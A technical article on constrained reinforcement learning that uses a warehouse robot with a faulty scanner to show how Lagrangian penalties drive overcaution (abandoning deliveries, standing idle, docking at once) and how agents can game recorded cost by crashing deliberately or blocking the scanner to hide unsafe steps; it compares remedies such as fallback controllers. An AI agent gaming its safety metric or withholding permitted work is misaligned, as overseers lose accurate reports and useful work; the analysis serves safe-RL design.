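The fault charges cause overcaution indirectly, through λ. Every policy has the same 30 charges, so they subtract 30λ from every policy's score and leave the ranking unchanged. But λ also multiplies real violations. Suppose a delivery earns 2 points and has a 10% chance of causing one unsafe step. At λ = 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.05 points, so the delivery is well worth making. λ reaches 20 within 400 batches, and the expected penalty is then 2 points, which cancels the reward. Eventually the robot gives up every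 delivery that carries any risk, and the best policy left may be to stand in an empty corner.

Repairing the scanner doesn't fix this immediately. A robot that stands still with a working scanner has a cost of zero, so λ falls by 0.25 per batch. If λ had reached 50, it would take 120 batches, or 3,600 episodes, to fall back to 20. The engineer would do better to reset λ after the repair.

### Stopping work to save budget

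The outcome is milder if the scanner drops out only while the robot is moving, for example because vibration shakes a loose connector. Standing still then adds no charges, and the robot reaches the limit of 25 charges after 833 moving steps. A robot that meets nobody can therefore stay within the limit by standing still for a sixth of the episode.

If the scanner also drops out while the robot is parked, the robot can lower its total cost only by ending the episode sooner. Suppose deliveries earn 0.05 points per step and the robot can end an episode by driving into its dock. Each step then earns 0.05 and loses 0.03λ, so once λ passes 1.67 the robot does best by docking immediately. Its recorded cost then drops to zero, λ falls, and work becomes worthwhile again. In theory, λ settles at about 1.67 and the robot works five sixths of the time.

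In practice, training may not settle this neatly. λ responds late, as Stooke and colleagues showed, so the robot could swing between working full episodes and doing no work. A policy that always docks on the first step also gets no experience of deliveries, so it could be slow to recover.

### What happens when researchers set impossible budgets

*AutoCost* (2023) reports the experiment closest to the case of a worn scanner. It tested cost limits of −0.1 and −1.0, which no policy could meet because a count of violations can't be negative. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts how far each update can move the policy, came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but its reward dropped significantly. The other learner, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.

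The second result makes sense, because a limit of zero already prevents λ from falling. But *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that CPO and Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero violations even with this limit. A designer who sets an impossible limit could therefore lose most of the reward and still have some violations.

Budgets that agents can meet also reduce reward. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark where agents act on camera images, PPO with a multiplier stayed close to its safety limits but often had the lowest reward. Tighter limits reduced its reward further. A version that used Stooke and colleagues' remedy for an oscillating multiplier met the limits consistently and most often beat the other methods, so the instability probably accounts for part of the lost reward.

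A constrained agent can have a low reward because it stands still, works slowly or takes long detours, so a low reward alone doesn't show that the agent stays safe by doing almost nothing. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) reports an agent that worked slowly. With a cost limit of 0.01, CPO learned a policy that took about 80 steps to finish a task, while a learner without a safety limit needed 47 to 50.

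### Pessimism in the wrong places

Some extra pessimism corrects a real error. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained to predict future cost tend to underestimate it. A learner over its budget looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, and often picks one whose cost the network has underestimated by chance. Compared with average costs over 1,000 episodes, the predictions were consistently too low in both CPO and the method of Stooke and colleagues.

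Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and raises the predicted cost of states that resemble them. They tested it with a budget of 25, running each method six times for 10 million steps. MICE had far fewer violations during training than the methods they compared it with, and similar or higher reward.

They then replaced the learned extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3, though the paper shows these results only in charts. A constant makes every state look more dangerous by the same amount, so it can't help the learner tell dangerous states from safe ones. The charges from a worn scanner have the same problem. The test differs from that case, though, because the constants were added only to the predicted cost, while a fault charge also raises the recorded cost that controls λ.

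Gao and colleagues also derived a bound on the true cost after an update. Apart from a term for the size of the update, it is

d − I

where I is the total extra cost under the new policy. Extra cost therefore acts like a smaller budget, as fault charges do, even where it corresponds to no danger.

In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens as the remaining budget shrinks. Their algorithm, DOPE+, adds a margin to each estimated cost to cover what it hasn't yet learned, and it considers only policies that meet the budget with the margins included. It also needs a policy that the designer already knows to be safe. They measured regret, the reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in their limit on regret is

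H^2.5 S √(AK) / (d − d₀)

Here H is the number of steps per episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of episodes, and d₀ is the average cost of the known safe policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot's known policy keeps away from people but has 15 fault charges per episode, so the gap d − d₀ is 10. If wear on the scanner raises the charges to 24, the gap shrinks to 1 and the main term becomes ten times larger. Early in training, the margins are so wide that there may be no policy that qualifies, so DOPE+ runs the known policy until it has enough data. The number of episodes this takes grows with 1/(d − d₀)², so shrinking the gap from 10 to 1 would make it a hundred times larger. At 25 charges, the known policy has no room left in the budget and the analysis no longer applies.

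Yu and colleagues also compared DOPE+ with an earlier algorithm that uses looser margins, over 200,000 episodes of a three-state test problem. DOPE+ lost less reward and neither algorithm exceeded the budget, so the older algorithm's extra pessimism made it no safer. However, a worn scanner's charges, unlike such margins, don't shrink as data accumulate.

### The freezing robot

Overcaution was a problem in robot navigation before anyone trained policies in this way. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that work well until their surroundings become too complex. The planner then classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

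*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why a robot can freeze in a crowd. The planner predicts each person's path separately, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks, until the places where people might be seem to fill the room. Trautman showed that better predictions don't always prevent this, because a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is about to walk. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, and the planner doesn't take into account that they would move aside for the robot.

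Besides freezing, the robot hit a wall in one run while trying to get out of people's way. Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria. The planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that allowed for it. These planners didn't learn from a safety cost, so the results aren't direct evidence about fault charges. They do show that a robot that wrongly rules out its safe options can end up taking a dangerous one.

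### When crashing costs less than carrying on

Suppose the robot's scanner fails with 100 steps left in the episode. Each remaining step adds a charge of 1 because it has no valid reading, while a collision adds a charge of 10 and ends the episode. Crashing immediately therefore leads to a smaller total charge (10) than carrying on to the end (100).

The robot also loses reward by crashing. With a reward of 0.05 points per step, carrying on scores 5 − 100λ and crashing scores −10λ, so crashing scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.056. At λ = 0.5, it scores 40 points higher.

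In general, ending an episode early pays when

λ × (cost of carrying on − cost of ending) > reward from carrying on − reward from ending

With n steps left, a reward of r per step, a charge of u on each step and a cost of K for the crash, this becomes

λ(nu − K) > nr

If nu is no larger than K, as in the last 10 steps of the episode here, the agent never gains by crashing. If nu is larger, the agent gains by crashing whenever λ is above nr/(nu − K), and a rising λ will eventually exceed that threshold.

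The worn scanner can lead to the same choice, even though it works 97% of the time. At the start of an episode, the robot can expect 30 fault charges if it carries on and 10 if it crashes at once. With 50 points of reward at stake, crashing pays when λ exceeds 2.5. Suppose the robot has no dock and meets nobody. The best policy within the budget then crashes at the start of one episode in four, because

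¾ × 30 + ¼ × 10 = 25

The record shows exact compliance, and the bound on true cost also holds because the crashes add an average of only 2.5 per episode. The problem is that the designer assigned a lower cost to a crash than to a day of harmless dropouts.

The robot can learn such a policy only after crashing by chance, which may well happen when its scanner is dead. It must also be able to detect that the scanner is dead, or it can't act differently when it is.

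There is some evidence for the mechanism behind the warehouse crash, though the crash itself is only a calculation. In Ford and colleagues' CartPole test, an agent that could only lose points ended its episodes quickly. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reached a similar result mathematically for idealised agents, which seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive. Once the penalty λu exceeds the reward r, the warehouse robot's net reward is negative on every step without a reading.

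### What each remedy gives up

A designer can change the charges or take the decision away from the agent. The table applies six such changes to the worn scanner and the dead one. The numbers for the dead scanner are costs that have not yet been multiplied by λ.

| Change | Scanner drops out on 3% of steps | Scanner dead for the last 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One charge per fault event | About 29 events per episode, still over budget | Carrying on costs 1, crashing 10 |
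| Separate budget of 35 for faults | Within the fault budget | Depends on the two multipliers |
| λ capped at 2 | λ stops at 2 | Carrying on costs 100, crashing 10 |
| Penalty only for episodes over budget | About 80% of full episodes are over budget | Crashing may carry no penalty |
| Crash cost includes the remaining steps | Still over budget | Carrying on costs 100, crashing 110 |
| Fixed controller takes over | Depends on whether takeovers are charged | The agent can't choose to crash |

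Charging once per event removes the agent's reason to crash, but also its reason to end a blockage. In the earlier unloading example, the robot blocked its scanner for 100 steps, 30 of which were unsafe. Under this rule, the whole blockage would add only 1 to the recorded cost. The recorded cost could be far below the true cost, so the worst-case bound no longer holds.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget and multiplier, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) presents the Lagrangian method this way. With a budget of 25 for recorded violations and a separate budget of 35 for faults, the worn scanner's faults no longer make the robot more cautious around people. Even a fault budget that is too small does less harm than a shared budget. The fault multiplier rises without limit, but the penalty is the same for every policy if they all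 have the same number of faults. This no longer holds if the robot can reduce its faults by ending the episode.

The drawback is that the limit on true cost is now 25 + 35 = 60. While faults stay within their budget, their multiplier can also fall to zero, and the robot can then hide unsafe steps without penalty. With 30 faults it didn't cause, it could hide about five unsafe steps per episode. The designer could prevent this by keeping the fault multiplier at or above the safety multiplier. But with the dead scanner, carrying on is penalized more than crashing whenever the fault multiplier is more than a tenth of the safety multiplier, so this correction brings back the incentive to crash.

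Capping λ keeps the reward relevant but lets the robot exceed its budget. At a cap of 2, the robot will accept an unsafe step for anything worth more than 2 points, however far over budget it already is, so the designer must again guess the right penalty in advance. A cap also doesn't prevent the crash, which becomes the robot's better option once λ reaches 0.056. The cap is useful as an alarm, because a λ that stays at its cap for many batches suggests a worn sensor or an unrealistic budget.

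**Penalties only for episodes over the limit.** *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent see its running total of cost. The agent receives no penalty while the total is within the limit. The step that takes it over the limit brings a penalty of λ times the whole total, and each further cost then brings its own penalty as it occurs.

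The paper illustrates the advantage with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes each earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty applies to the third route as well, so λ has to reach 2.6 before the learner favours that route. The paper's rule doesn't penalise the third route, so a λ of 1.1 is enough. Under the same rule, the warehouse robot would receive no penalty for ten harmless dropouts in an episode with 15 or fewer unsafe steps.

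But Jiang and colleagues' rule is a weaker deterrent below the limit. They prove that, at the same λ, it leads to at least as much cost as the ordinary rule in episodes that stay within the limit. A robot that already has 5 charges could block its scanner for 20 steps without a penalty. The rule also makes crashing more attractive. If the robot had no charges before its scanner failed, a crash would bring its total to 10, which is within the limit, so the robot would not be penalized.

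One version of the method also starts λ at a chosen value, shrinks it by 5% when recent episodes have all stayed within the limit, and never raises it. A worn scanner therefore can't increase λ, but the starting value then has the same weakness as a cap.

The program can remove the gain from crashing by adding u to the recorded cost for every step the crash cuts off. A crash with 100 steps left then adds 110. This makes the recorded cost much noisier, since a crash at step 500 adds 510 and raises the average of a 30-episode batch by 17.

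The designer also has to decide how many violations to count when an episode ends harmlessly. If docking with a dead scanner counts as 100 violations, the robot doesn't lower its count by stopping instead of driving on blind. If docking counts as zero, a robot with a worn scanner can avoid its charges by docking and doing no work.

*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by not penalizing missing readings. Its simulated car loses 500 points for a crash and 100 for a minor collision. It gets small, nonnegative rewards for moving and zero when lidar data are missing, so crashing can't save it any points. But this removes the deterrent against hiding danger, and if the zero also replaces the collision penalty, a collision during a gap in the data would go unpenalized.

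A fixed penalty for ending an episode also gives the agent little information about what led to the ending. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studied a driving game in which hidden penalties build up until an observer stops the car. Its method, designed for such terminations, earned twice the reward of the best standard variant. The comparison included a fixed penalty for being stopped.

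The most direct protection is a fallback controller, a fixed program that takes over when readings fail and, for example, brings the robot to a gentle stop. The learned policy then can't choose to crash, whatever λ is. Overriding a learner need not slow its training much. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, a correction controller overrode unsafe actions and prevented all violations, while CPO had some during training. The overridden learner improved about as fast as it did without a safety limit.

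The warehouse fallback would have to be safe without the dead scanner, and stopping isn't safe for every robot. The designer must also decide whether to charge for steps the fallback controls. If those steps carry no charge, the robot can park among people and block its scanner, losing only deliveries. If each step carries a charge of 1, the dead scanner still adds 100 charges and raises λ, even though the agent can no longer prevent them. Charging once per takeover keeps some deterrent without letting charges build up during a long outage. But the worn scanner would still trigger about 29 takeovers per episode, so the designer would have to replace it or raise the budget.
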